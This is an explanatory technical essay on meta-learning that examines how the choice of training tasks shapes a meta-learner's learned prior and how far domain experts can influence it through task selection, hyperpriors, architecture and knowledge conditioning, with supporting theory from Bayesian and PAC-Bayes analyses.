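# How the choice of training tasks shapes what a meta-learner assumes, and how far experts can influence it

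## Inductive bias, meta-learning and the ways an expert can act

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program trains on many small learning problems so that it can later learn a new one from a few examples. Engineers use it when data are scarce, as with a rare disease or a bird species that few people have photographed. Training on the earlier problems gives the program assumptions about what solutions tend to look like, which it applies to the new one. In ordinary machine learning, a person who knows the field supplies many of these assumptions by hand. A meta-learner gets them mostly from its training problems, so it is unclear how much a doctor or a meteorologist can still influence them.

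### Why a learner needs assumptions at all

Suppose a learner sees three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and must predict the value at 2.5. The line y = x passes through all three and gives 2.5. The wave y = x + sin(πx) also passes through them and gives 3.5. The cubic y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) fits just as well and gives about 4.4. Multiplying the cubic's last term by another number keeps the curve on the three points and can move the prediction to any value, so the data alone give no reason to prefer one answer over another.

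A learner's inductive bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the data. This is Tom Mitchell's standard definition from 1980, which Gordon and desJardins quote in their 1995 survey. A learner without a bias could not predict anything, so the term is not a criticism. In *Learning with Limited Samples*, Chen, Jose and colleagues (2022) locate the inductive bias in two choices that come before any data: the class of models the learner may use, and the algorithm that picks one of them.

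Experts have well-worn ways of shaping those choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Towards Automated Knowledge Integration from Human-Interpretable Representations*, mention feature selection, specialised loss functions, architectures and data augmentation. The three points show how each works:

- Features are the inputs that the learner receives. An expert who suspects a regular cycle can add sin(πx) as an input, which makes the wave easy to express.
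- The loss is the number that training drives down. A penalty on any stretch where the curve falls rules out the wave. It does not rule out the cubic, whose slope, 3(x − 1)², is never negative.
- An architecture that can draw only straight lines leaves a single candidate.
- Data augmentation adds artificial examples that follow from something the expert knows. If the true function satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), the expert can add the points (−1, −1) and (−2, −2). Now the cubic fails and the wave survives.

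With a well-chosen bias, the learner needs fewer examples and fewer training steps, as Chen and colleagues explain. Some methods also guarantee the desired property. For example, a model that can draw only straight lines will never draw a curve. However, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that building in even a requirement as simple as "this curve never falls" often takes considerable engineering, and much of what experts know has no formula.

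### Learning the assumptions from other tasks

Meta-learning began as a substitute for this kind of expertise. Chen and colleagues present it as a remedy when nobody knows enough about a problem to tailor the bias by hand but data from related problems are available.

A task is one such learning problem, with a few examples to learn from (the context set) and further examples to predict (the target set). The theory assumes that tasks come from a task environment, which is a probability distribution over tasks. The meta-learner trains on only a finite sample of them, the meta-training tasks. The sample's task diversity is how much of the space of possible tasks it covers. Researchers measure this in several ways, such as by the number of distinct tasks or the spread between them. An out-of-environment task is one that the environment would rarely or never produce.

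Training runs in two nested loops. The inner loop learns one task: a procedure *A*, with adjustable settings θ, takes the context set and returns a predictor. The outer loop improves the procedure. It measures how well the predictor does on the target set, averages this over many tasks and changes θ to bring the average error down. With *C* for context sets, *T* for target sets and *K* meta-training tasks, the outer loop solves

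$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{T_k}\big(A_{\theta}(C_k)\big),$$

where *L* is the error on the target set of task *k*. The predictors for the individual tasks are by-products; what the meta-learner keeps is θ. When a new task arrives, θ stays fixed and only the inner loop runs.

The learned prior is the preference over solutions that θ encodes before the meta-learner receives any data from the new task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define it as the distribution over functions that the meta-learner would use for its predictions if the context set were empty. In the three-point example, a meta-learner trained only on straight lines would favour straight lines before it received the first point.

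The designer still chooses the model class and the general form of the inner loop, and decides which settings the outer loop may change, such as the starting weights, the learning rate or a shared set of features. Before meta-training begins, the designer can also set a hyperprior, a preference among possible learned priors, for example by penalising values of θ far from a chosen point.

### Where the learned prior sits

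#### A shared starting point

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, is the method of Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Here θ is the set of weights from which a neural network starts to learn each task. The inner loop takes one or a few steps of ordinary gradient descent on the context set, each of which nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error:

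$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{C_i}(\theta).$$

The outer loop then tests the adjusted weights θᵢ on the target sets of a batch of tasks, and moves the original starting point:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{T_i}(\theta_i).$$

Here α and β are step sizes. Because θᵢ depends on θ, computing the second gradient requires differentiating through the first. *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (2018) notes that this introduces higher-order derivatives. Researchers still use the procedure in this form, for instance in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026).

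One of the original experiments shows the learned prior clearly. Each task was a sine wave with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5.0 and a phase between 0 and π, and the network had to reconstruct the wave from a handful of points. After meta-training, it could do this even when all the points lay in one half of the input range. Finn and colleagues also trained a comparison network on all the waves at once and then adjusted it to the same few points. That network overfitted badly, which they attributed to the contradictory outputs it had been trained to produce for different waves. The meta-trained network was small, with two hidden layers of 40 units, and had nothing periodic in its design. Its assumption that curves are waves came from the tasks, and so indirectly from the three researchers who chose them.

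*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) treats the learned initialisation as the model's inductive bias. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) makes this idea exact for linear regression with squared error. In that case, taking a fixed number of gradient steps from the initialisation θ gives the same answer as finding the most probable solution by Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior centred on θ. The prior's spread depends on the inputs, the step size and the number of steps. Taking fewer steps keeps the solution closer to θ, which amounts to a stronger prior. For deep networks, the correspondence is only implicit.

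Researchers dispute whether a starting point should be called a "prior". *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) replies to an experiment by McCoy and Griffiths, who wrote down a Bayesian model that gives simple artificial languages higher probability, drew languages from it and used them to meta-train a recurrent network with MAML. The critics argue that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses that keeps acting throughout learning, whereas an initialisation is a single hypothesis that later training can move away from.

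McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues extended this to 55 passes, the network overfitted on all 56 test languages, though much more visibly on some than on others. In one language, every string consists of a's followed by an equal number of b's. After training on 1,000 such strings, the network predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 a's, while the Bayesian learner used as the standard had found the rule for every length. Well and colleagues tested only one of the 40 published networks, but they chose it at random, and the others differ only in their random seed. The term "learned prior" still applies, but only in a looser sense: it describes the preference that the starting weights and a short inner loop produce together, so the length of the inner loop is part of the prior.

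#### A shared feature space

Prototypical networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, designed for classification, put the learned prior in a measure of similarity. A network *f* turns each image into a point in a feature space. For a new task, the method averages the points of each class in the context set to get a prototype, **c**ₖ for class *k*, and assigns a new image *x* to the classes with probability

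$$p(y=k \mid x) \propto \exp\big(-d(f(x), \mathbf{c}_k)\big),$$

where *d* is a distance. The weights of *f* do not change for the new task. Everything that the meta-training tasks taught the system lies in which images *f* places near each other. If none of those tasks required the system to tell birds apart by the shape of the beak, *f* may well ignore beaks, and averaging a few new photographs will not bring them back.

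The designers strongly influenced what the system learned by choosing the distance measure and the number of classes in each training task, and neither choice required knowledge of the images themselves. Using squared Euclidean distance amounts to assuming that each class forms a round cloud in the feature space, and Snell and colleagues found that it did much better than the more common cosine similarity. They also got better results when the training tasks contained more classes than the test tasks, perhaps because harder distinctions force the system to learn finer features.

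#### A network that does the learning itself

An amortised meta-learner is a network that maps a context set to predictions without further training on the new task. Prototypical networks are one example, since they learn a new task just by computing an average. *Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) introduced another, the neural process, which returns a distribution over whole functions so that a user can see how uncertain the prediction is.

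*Conditional Neural Processes* (2018) compares neural processes with an older tool, the Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions that the practitioner specifies in advance. With a Gaussian process, the practitioner supplies prior knowledge through assumptions, for instance about how smooth the function is. A neural process learns this knowledge from the training data, which is more convenient but removes the expert's familiar way of shaping what the model assumes.

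Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, can do the same through in-context learning, in which the examples of the new task go into the model's input and the weights stay fixed. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduces prior-data fitted networks. A person writes a synthetic task generator, a program that produces artificial datasets at random, and the transformer learns to predict held-out points in each dataset. After enough training, its output approximates what exact Bayesian inference would give if the generator were the prior. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes how the network then makes predictions at test time in a single pass, without any adaptation.

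All these amortised systems store the learned prior across the weights of the whole network, so an expert has no single number or starting point to inspect. Sampling functions from a neural process with an empty context set gives an expert an impression of the prior, but no way to edit it.

### The claim and its two readings

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that priors from meta-learning are "largely black-box in nature, intractably dependent on the choice of meta ...". They add that it is impossible to condition the learner on outside information about a task once meta-training is over. They write this in their paper's introduction to motivate a new method, and they combine several claims that could be true or false independently.

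People may still be able to influence a meta-learner's prior when it is a black box, meaning that nobody can read it off the weights, and when it depends intractably on the training tasks, meaning that nobody can work out in advance which prior a given collection will produce. If anything, strong dependence on the tasks gives more influence to whoever chooses them, although the effect of the choice may be hard to foresee. This difficulty varies from system to system. The link between tasks and prior is obscure for a collection of photographs from the internet, but about as clear as such links get for a prior-data fitted network, because a person wrote the program that generates the tasks and can read it, and the network is trained to reproduce the inferences that follow from it.

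The remark about conditioning is different in kind, and it supports a narrow reading of the claim, that an expert cannot adjust a standard meta-learner after training. This follows almost directly from the design, because the procedure *A* receives information about a new task only through the context set, which cannot include a sentence such as "this patient group responds slowly". *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) describes the network as fixed once pre-training ends.

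The word "standard" matters here, however, because experts still have some ways to intervene. MAML's inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, so a user can run it for more steps to reduce the influence of the starting point, or add a penalty to the loss as in conventional machine learning. With any meta-learner, an expert can add artificial examples to the context set. These are real interventions, but they don't change the learned prior itself.

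The claim could also be read broadly, to mean that experts have little influence of any kind on meta-learned assumptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do not assert this, and their own proposal gives experts influence, but a reader could easily infer it from the words "black-box" and "intractably". The narrow reading is mostly about how the systems work, while the broad one raises an empirical question, and the answer depends on when experts can act and what they can act on.

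### Where an expert can enter

Three entry points bear on the broad reading:

- Choosing or generating the tasks. An expert can decide which datasets go into the meta-training collection, in what proportions, or can write a synthetic task generator that embodies what the field knows. This happens before meta-training. It shapes the prior for every later task at once, so it suits general knowledge of a domain better than facts about one case.
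- Setting the architecture and the hyperprior. The distance in a prototypical network belongs here, as does the number of inner steps in MAML. Grant and colleagues show that choosing the optimiser for the inner loop amounts to choosing a prior over its solutions. An architectural constraint can hold however many tasks the system sees, whereas a hyperprior is a preference that the evidence from a large task collection tends to outweigh.
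- Supplying information with the new task. Knowledge conditioning gives the meta-learner a description of the task as an extra input, so that the learned prior depends on it. In symbols, a prior *p*(*f*) over functions becomes *p*(*f* | *K*), where *K* now stands for the description, which could be a table of attributes or a sentence in English.

The last of these lets an expert influence an individual task, which a standard meta-learner does not allow on the narrow reading. In 2017, Snell and colleagues used an early version of it to classify bird species with no example photographs, computing each species' prototype from a description. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar sketch how to extend the idea to the other families of meta-learner. In MAML, a second network would translate the description into starting weights. In an amortised meta-learner, the description would be an input alongside the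 context set, as in their own informed neural process.

The meta-learner can learn what descriptions mean only if it sees them alongside the data during meta-training, so somebody has to write or collect them for a large number of tasks. For a rare disease, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest training on common diseases, with descriptions from medical textbooks. An expert cannot use descriptions to guide a network that its developers trained without them.

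## Theory: why the training tasks determine the learned prior

A short proof shows that, in one idealised case, a meta-learner's assumptions come from its training tasks. In this case, the meta-learner outputs probabilities and trains on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.69 if it gave the correct answer a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. Prior-data fitted networks train this way.

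### From average loss to a prior

Let π be the task environment, so that π(*f*) is the probability that it produces the task with true function *f*. Each training step draws a function *f* from π, then a context set *C*, then a target example with input *x* and correct answer *y*. The network receives *C* and *x* and returns a probability *q*(*y* | *x*, *C*) for each possible answer. Over an endless supply of tasks, its average loss is

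$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{C,x,y\mid f}\big[-\log q(y\mid x,C)\big].$$

The network never receives *f* itself. Different tasks can produce the same context set and the same input, and the network must then give all of them the same answer. It therefore helps to group the training steps by *C* and *x*. Within one group, the correct answers occur with frequencies *p*(*y* | *x*, *C*), and the average loss is

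$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x,C)\log q(y\mid x,C) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy *H*(*p*) measures how uncertain the answer remains given only *C* and *x*, and the network cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), measures how far *q* is from *p*. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two agree, so the best possible network returns *p*. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* uses the same decomposition to show that the training loss equals the average divergence from *p* plus a constant.

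It remains to work out what *p* is. By the rules of probability,

$$p(y\mid x,C)=\int p(y\mid x,f)\,p(f\mid C)\,df,\qquad p(f\mid C)\ \propto\ \pi(f)\prod_{(x_i,y_i)\in C}p(y_i\mid x_i,f).$$

This is the Bayesian posterior predictive, which averages the predictions of all possible functions, weighting each by its probability given the context set. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) state this result as a theorem in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. In the second formula, π(*f*) is in the position of the prior in Bayes' rule. It is determined by how often each kind of task came up in training, whether or not anyone believed those frequencies were right for the problem at hand. If the context set is empty, the product disappears and only π(*f*) is left, so the learned prior is the task environment.

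Suppose the environment contains only the line, the wave and the cubic from the three-point example, and produces them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. Each curve fits the three points equally well, so the product is the same for all three and cancels. At an input of 2.5, the best predictor therefore gives 90% probability to the line's value of 2.5, 9% to the wave's 3.5 and 1% to the cubic's 4.4. If the environment had produced waves 90% of the time, the best predictor would have given 90% to 3.5 after seeing the same three points.

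An expert who knows that the quantity follows a cycle would expect the wave, but the loss contains only the environment, the data and the network's output, with no term for the expert's belief. Knowledge conditioning adds the description *D* alongside *C*. The same derivation still holds, and the prior becomes π(*f* | *D*).

The proof does not depend much on using log loss. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) train a transformer on squared error, for which the best output is the mean of the posterior predictive, about 2.6 in the example. The prior behind that mean is still the task environment.

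### A finite collection as the prior

A real meta-learner practises on a finite number of tasks, *n*. If training can draw fresh examples from each of them, the derivation goes through with an equal weight of 1/*n* on every training task in place of π. The exact minimiser is then

$$\hat q(y\mid x,C)=\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k(C)\,p(y\mid x,f_k),\qquad w_k(C)\ \propto\prod_{(x_i,y_i)\in C}p(y_i\mid x_i,f_k).$$

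This predictor only mixes the tasks it was trained on, and every other function has a prior probability of zero. Suppose the training tasks are noisy straight lines with slopes of 1, 2 and 3, and the new task has a slope of 2.4. As the context set grows, the probability the predictor assigns to a slope of 2, the nearest training task, approaches 100%.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a small transformer on tasks that were each a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, shown one pair at a time. When all matchings are equally likely, the Bayesian predictor spreads its probability evenly over the outputs that have not yet appeared. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, and training used 100,000. If a predictor had exactly those 100,000 as its prior, about 15 of them would agree with the first three pairs of a new matching. On average, fewer than one would agree with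 the first four, so the formula would often have no matchings left to average. The transformer did not fail in this way on 2,000 new matchings, which shows that a trained network can depart from the exact minimiser and, in this case, benefit from doing so.

Often each training task comes with a single fixed dataset. Exact minimisation then determines even less of the network's behaviour, since it fixes the answers only for the context sets in the collection. Two networks that agree on those sets have the same loss even if they differ on all others, so what a network does with a new context set depends on its architecture and training procedure.

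### How the tasks outweigh an expert's belief

A hyperprior adds a term to the loss, and it works best when the expert can interpret the learned settings. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications* (Jose and Simeone, 2021) describes a simple method of this kind, called biased regularisation. For each task, the inner loop fits weights *w* to the data, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖*w* − *u*‖² for moving away from a shared vector *u*, which the meta-learner infers from the training tasks. If each task is a different hospital and one of the weights is the effect of a drug dose on blood pressure, a pharmacologist may well have a view about that weight's typical value.

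With a single weight, it is easy to calculate how much that view counts. Suppose that the true effects in the different hospitals vary around an average μ with a variance of 1, and that each hospital's data estimate its own effect with an error variance of 0.25. One hospital's estimate then differs from μ with a variance of 1.25, and the average over *n* hospitals differs from it with a variance of 1.25/*n*. The pharmacologist's best guess for μ is *m*, with a variance of *s*². Assuming normal distributions, Bayes' rule weights each source by the inverse of its variance:

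$$\hat\mu = w\,m+(1-w)\,\bar a,\qquad w=\frac{1/s^2}{1/s^2+n/1.25},$$

where ā is the average of the hospitals' estimates. The expert's weight *w* falls as tasks accumulate:

| Variance of the expert's belief, *s*² | 5 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 93% | 56% |

The expert and the tasks have equal weight when *n* = 1.25/*s*². An expert with a variance of 1 has as much weight as 1.25 hospitals, and one with a variance of 0.001 has as much as 1,250. Larger datasets would make little difference, because even perfect data from every hospital would only lower the 1.25 to 1.

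A firm belief (a small *s*²) changes slowly as tasks accumulate, even when it is wrong. If the pharmacologist's guess is off by 2 units, the expected error in the estimate of μ after 100 tasks is about 0.02 when *s*² = 1 and 1.85 when *s*² = 0.001. A constraint built into an architecture is the limiting case where *s*² is zero, so no number of tasks can outweigh it.

Additional training tasks dilute only beliefs about μ, the average over tasks. Suppose the expert knows something about the new hospital itself, such as an unusual mix of patients, and can use it to predict the hospital's effect independently of the new data, with a variance of 0.25, the same as that of the hospital's context set. After many training tasks, the best estimate for the new hospital gives 44% of the weight to the expert's prediction, 44% to the context set and 11% to the learned prior, and further training tasks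 hardly change these shares. But a standard meta-learner has no input for such information.

The argument does not depend on normal distributions. For any two candidate priors, *P*₁ and *P*₂, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{\Pr(P_1\mid\text{tasks})}{\Pr(P_2\mid\text{tasks})}=\log\frac{\Pr(P_1)}{\Pr(P_2)}+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(\text{data}_k\mid P_1)}{p(\text{data}_k\mid P_2)}.$$

The expert sets the first term on the right once, while the sum gains a term with every task. An expert who considers *P*₁ a million times more plausible than *P*₂ contributes log 10⁶, or about 13.8. If each task favours *P*₂ by 0.1 on average, about 138 tasks cancel this out. The expert's opinion can outweigh any number of such tasks only if it gives *P*₂ a probability of zero.

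Cannella and colleagues prove a strong version of this for count data. The statistician observes one random count for each of *n* unknown rates, all drawn from the same unknown distribution *G*₀ on a bounded range. Each rate is in effect a task with a single example. The researchers train the network on artificial datasets generated from a hyperprior over *G*₀, where each draw is a mixture of a few spikes with random positions and heights. An estimator that is exactly Bayesian under this hyperprior has only slightly more squared error than one that knows *G*₀. Whatever *G*₀ is, the difference shrinks in proportion to log³*n* / (*n* (log log *n*)²) or faster, which is within a factor of log *n* of the best possible rate.

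The proof relies on posterior contraction, in which the estimator's posterior concentrates around *G*₀ as counts accumulate. This requires a "thick" hyperprior, one that puts enough probability near every possible *G*₀. Cannella and colleagues point out that such a hyperprior needs no careful engineering, but an expert's choice between two thick hyperpriors also makes little difference once data are plentiful. The theorem does not cover a hyperprior that rules out the region around *G*₀. The network receives the counts as input after training, so a large enough dataset can override even the preferences that someone wrote into a synthetic task generator. The theorem applies to the exact Bayesian estimator, and Cannella and colleagues assume that a transformer can approximate it. The number of training datasets that they can show to be sufficient grows faster than any power of *n*.

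### The price of leaving the hyperprior

The Bayesian calculation is only as good as its model of how tasks vary. PAC-Bayes (probably approximately correct Bayesian) theory supports a similar conclusion under weaker assumptions, mainly that the training tasks and the new task are independent draws from the same environment.

Pentina and Lampert (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, extended the theory to meta-learning. The meta-learner starts with a hyperprior 𝒫 and uses the training tasks to replace it with a hyperposterior 𝒬, an updated distribution over priors. For each task, it draws a prior *P* from 𝒬 and combines it with the task's data to get a distribution *Q* over solutions. For losses between 0 and 1, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

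$$\mathrm{er}(\mathcal Q)\ \le\ \widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal Q)+\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}+\tfrac{1}{n\sqrt{m}}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\frac{1}{n\sqrt{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P)+c(n,m,\delta).$$

- er(𝒬) is the expected error on a new task from the environment, which nobody can measure directly.
- êr(𝒬) is the average error on the data of the training tasks.
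- KL(𝒬‖𝒫) is how far the meta-learner has moved from the hyperprior.
- KL(*Q*ᵢ‖*P*) is how far the solution to task *i* had to move from the prior. Here *m* is the harmonic mean of the numbers of examples per task.
- *c* depends only on *n*, *m* and δ, so the choice of 𝒬 does not affect it.

A meta-learner can choose 𝒬 by minimising the right-hand side. KL(𝒬‖𝒫) then penalises disagreement with whoever wrote the hyperprior, and the bracket in front of it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With 25 examples per task, the bracket is 0.49 for 5 tasks, 0.10 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. The sum over tasks is an average, so it need not shrink as *n* grows, and only more examples per task reliably reduce it.

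Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, show why the per-task penalty for leaving the hyperprior falls as tasks are added. They split the total complexity penalty into one KL(𝒬‖𝒫) term and a separate KL(*Q*ᵢ‖*P*) term for each task. The penalty for leaving the hyperprior is counted only once, while a better prior reduces the penalty on every task.

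How long an expert's view lasts again depends on how firm it is. In one of Pentina and Lampert's examples, each prior is a normal distribution over the weights of a linear predictor, and the hyperprior places its centre near zero, with a variance of σ. Moving the centre by a distance *d* adds *d*²/(2σ) to the divergence, so a move of 2 units adds 2 if σ is 1 and 2,000 if σ is 0.001. Suppose the move lowers the training error by 0.1 and leaves the other terms unchanged, again with 25 examples per task. Under this bound, the move becomes worthwhile at a little over 400 tasks if σ is 1 and at about 400 million if σ is 0.001. These thresholds are very cautious, because the bound has to hold for any environment.

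Later bounds differ on whether the price ever disappears. Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, derive a penalty for each task that contains the hyperprior's divergence as well:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P)+\log(2nm_i/\delta)}{2(m_i-1)}}.$$

If the number of examples per task, *m*ᵢ, stays fixed, this weight does not go to zero however many tasks there are. Taken at face value, the bound implies that the expert's hyperprior would keep some influence indefinitely. *PACOH* (Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a different proof. In its bound, the weight on KL(𝒬‖𝒫) is 1/λ + 1/(*n*β), where the analyst chooses λ and β. Setting λ = √*n* and β = √*m* gives the same weight as in Pentina and Lampert's bound. Setting λ = *n* and β = *m* makes the weight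 fall faster, roughly as 1/*n*, but leaves a gap in the bound that never shrinks to zero. Since the *PACOH* theorem also covers the bounded losses that Amit and Meir assume, the remaining weight in their bound most likely comes from their proof, which bounds each task separately, and not from learning itself.

Rothfuss and colleagues also find the hyperposterior that minimises their bound, assuming that the inner loop itself is optimal:

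$$\mathcal Q^*(P)\ \propto\ \mathcal P(P)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda}{n\beta+\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln Z(S_i,P)\Big).$$

With log loss and β = *m*, *Z*(*S*ᵢ, *P*) is the probability that the prior *P* gives to the data of task *i*, and the formula becomes Bayes' rule with a discount on the evidence. For λ = *n*, the discount factor is 1/(*m* + 1). In the million-to-one case, with ten examples per task, cancelling the expert's opinion would take about 1,520 tasks, compared with 138 under exact Bayes. The discount makes the hyperprior's influence last longer, as a precaution against overfitting to the training tasks.

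Rothfuss and colleagues tested when this precaution matters by comparing one of their meta-learners with a similar one that had no hyperprior, on two artificial regression environments. The one without a hyperprior did much better on its training tasks than on new ones, while theirs showed hardly any such gap. The difference between the two meta-learners was largest with fewer than 100 training tasks and vanished as the number grew, much as the theory predicts. However, their hyperprior was a normal distribution centred on zero, which contains no knowledge of any field, so the experiment indicates when a hyperprior has an effect but did not test whether an expert could write a better one. Some fields do have fewer than 100 training tasks. In the same paper, Rothfuss and colleagues learn a prior for designing vaccine peptides from only five tasks, each for a different variant of an immune-system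 gene.

Amit and Meir also use a zero-centred normal hyperprior, which they note penalises large weights. A more informed hyperprior would be difficult to specify, because a pharmacologist can have an opinion about the effect of a dose but hardly about one weight among the millions in a deep network. According to *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (2024), the earlier PAC-Bayes bounds also do not apply to many practical meta-learners, because these do not update a hyperprior into a hyperposterior.

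### What the designer still fixes

A meta-learner without an explicit hyperprior still makes assumptions that don't come from its tasks. Chen and colleagues call these the meta-inductive bias, which consists of the choice of which settings the outer loop may change and which algorithm changes them. They add that the nesting has no end, because any further level of learning would bring its own assumptions.

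Fixing a setting is like using a hyperprior that gives zero probability to every other value. In biased regularisation, for example, the designer may let the outer loop learn the centre *u* from the tasks but fix λ, the strength of the penalty that pulls solutions towards *u*. Then even if hospitals differ widely, adding training tasks will not loosen the penalty.

Architecture works in the same way. The transformer in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* receives no information about the order of the context examples, so shuffling them cannot change its predictions. If an expert knows that the true function satisfies *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*), an engineer can take any network *g* and use [*g*(*x*) − *g*(−*x*)]/2 as the prediction. The predicted function then has this symmetry, even if many training tasks lack it. In that case, the outer loop finds the best symmetric predictor, which is no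 longer the posterior predictive of the environment.

It might seem safest to leave as much as possible to the outer loop. However, Chen and colleagues warn that if the meta-inductive bias is too broad for the number of tasks, the learned prior may fit the training tasks and fail on new ones, which they call meta-overfitting. Jose and Simeone quantify the risk for meta-learners such as MAML that keep the context and target sets apart. Let *U* be the learned settings, *Z* the data from *n* training tasks, and *v* a number that reflects how much the loss can vary. The average gap between the loss on new tasks and the loss on training tasks is then at most

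$$\sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}\,I(U;Z)},$$

where the mutual information *I*(*U*; *Z*) measures how strongly the settings depend on the training data. If an expert fixes every setting in advance, the mutual information is zero and so is the average gap, although the loss may be high on old and new tasks alike. Dependence on the training tasks is therefore what allows a meta-learner to improve on the expert's assumptions, and it is also what exposes the meta-learner to an unrepresentative collection. With few tasks, there is a good case for letting someone who knows the field fix more of the settings.

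### What the proof assumes

The proof that the task environment becomes the prior applies to the exact minimiser of the loss. To match it, a network must be able to represent the posterior predictive, and training must find the minimum. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the theorem does not establish whether any particular architecture can do this. In one of their memory tasks, a transformer reached 100% accuracy, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, stayed at chance after training on the same tasks. The trained network therefore depends on its design as well as on the tasks, which determine the ideal predictor.

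The decomposition of the loss gives some idea of where a network falls short of the ideal. Training reduces the network's average divergence from the posterior predictive, with each context set weighted by how often it comes up. A large error on a context set that comes up once in a million steps adds almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to correct it. The posterior may not even be defined for context sets that the environment never produces, and a guarantee for them would need further assumptions.

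By design, MAML can reach only predictors within a few gradient steps of its starting point. The training tasks still determine that starting point, but the result need not be the ideal Bayesian predictor for the environment, except in special cases such as the linear case that Grant and colleagues analysed.

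## Theory: what can be guaranteed for tasks outside the training environment

Learning theory offers guarantees for new tasks that come from the same environment as the training tasks. Every guarantee for a task outside that environment needs a further assumption about how the task resembles the training tasks.

### The guarantee inside the environment

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, gave the theory its standard form (the paper first appeared in 2000). In this model, the learner chooses between hypothesis spaces. A hypothesis space ℋ is a set of candidate solutions, such as all the predictors that an engineer could build from one set of features, so choosing ℋ means choosing an inductive bias. A good space contains a good solution to almost any task from the environment π. Its error is therefore

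$$\mathrm{er}(\mathcal H)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathrm{er}_f(h)\Big],$$

where er_*f*(*h*) is the error of solution *h* on the task with true function *f*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can compute this average over the whole environment. The learner works instead with êr(ℋ), the lowest error that ℋ allows on each training task's examples, averaged over the tasks.

With *n* training tasks and *m* examples of each, Baxter proves that er(ℋ) ≤ êr(ℋ) + ε for every available ℋ at once, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

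$$n\ \ge\ \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8C_1}{\delta},\qquad m\ \ge\ \max\Big\{\frac{256}{n\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8C_2}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}.$$

*C*₁ is roughly the number of noticeably different hypothesis spaces the learner can choose from, and *C*₂ is roughly the number of different combinations of solutions to the *n* tasks. The learner needs many tasks to learn about the environment and many examples to learn each task, and extra examples cannot make up for too few tasks.

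The constants are very conservative. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula always gives at least about 130,000 tasks with 6,400 examples each. Baxter mentions an experiment in which features trained on 400 Japanese characters worked for some 2,600 others, although the features had several hundred thousand adjustable weights. The theorem is more useful for showing how the requirements scale. For *k* neural-network features with *W* weights in total, the number of tasks grows in proportion to *W*, and the number of examples per task in proportion to *k* + *W*/*n*. Ignoring constants, 50 features with 100,000 weights would need about 100,000 tasks with 51 examples each. A new task would then need about 50 examples, because only the weights that combine the features remain to be learned. Baxter could not show that so many tasks are necessary.

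Even inside the environment, the guarantee applies only to the average error across tasks. If er(ℋ) is 0.05, up to 10% of tasks could still have a best possible error of 0.5. Complete failure on a kind of task that makes up 1% of the environment would add only 0.01 to the average.

The proof has two steps, which correspond to what Jose and Simeone call within-task and environment-level uncertainty. The first step compares errors on the *m* examples with true errors on the same *n* tasks, and it works however those tasks were chosen. The second step compares the average true error over the *n* tasks with the average over the environment. Baxter treats each task as a single data point and applies the ordinary theorem about learning from examples. That theorem requires the training points to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the test points, so this is the step that requires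 the new task to come from π. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, describes the same assumption as central to a Bayesian version of the theory.

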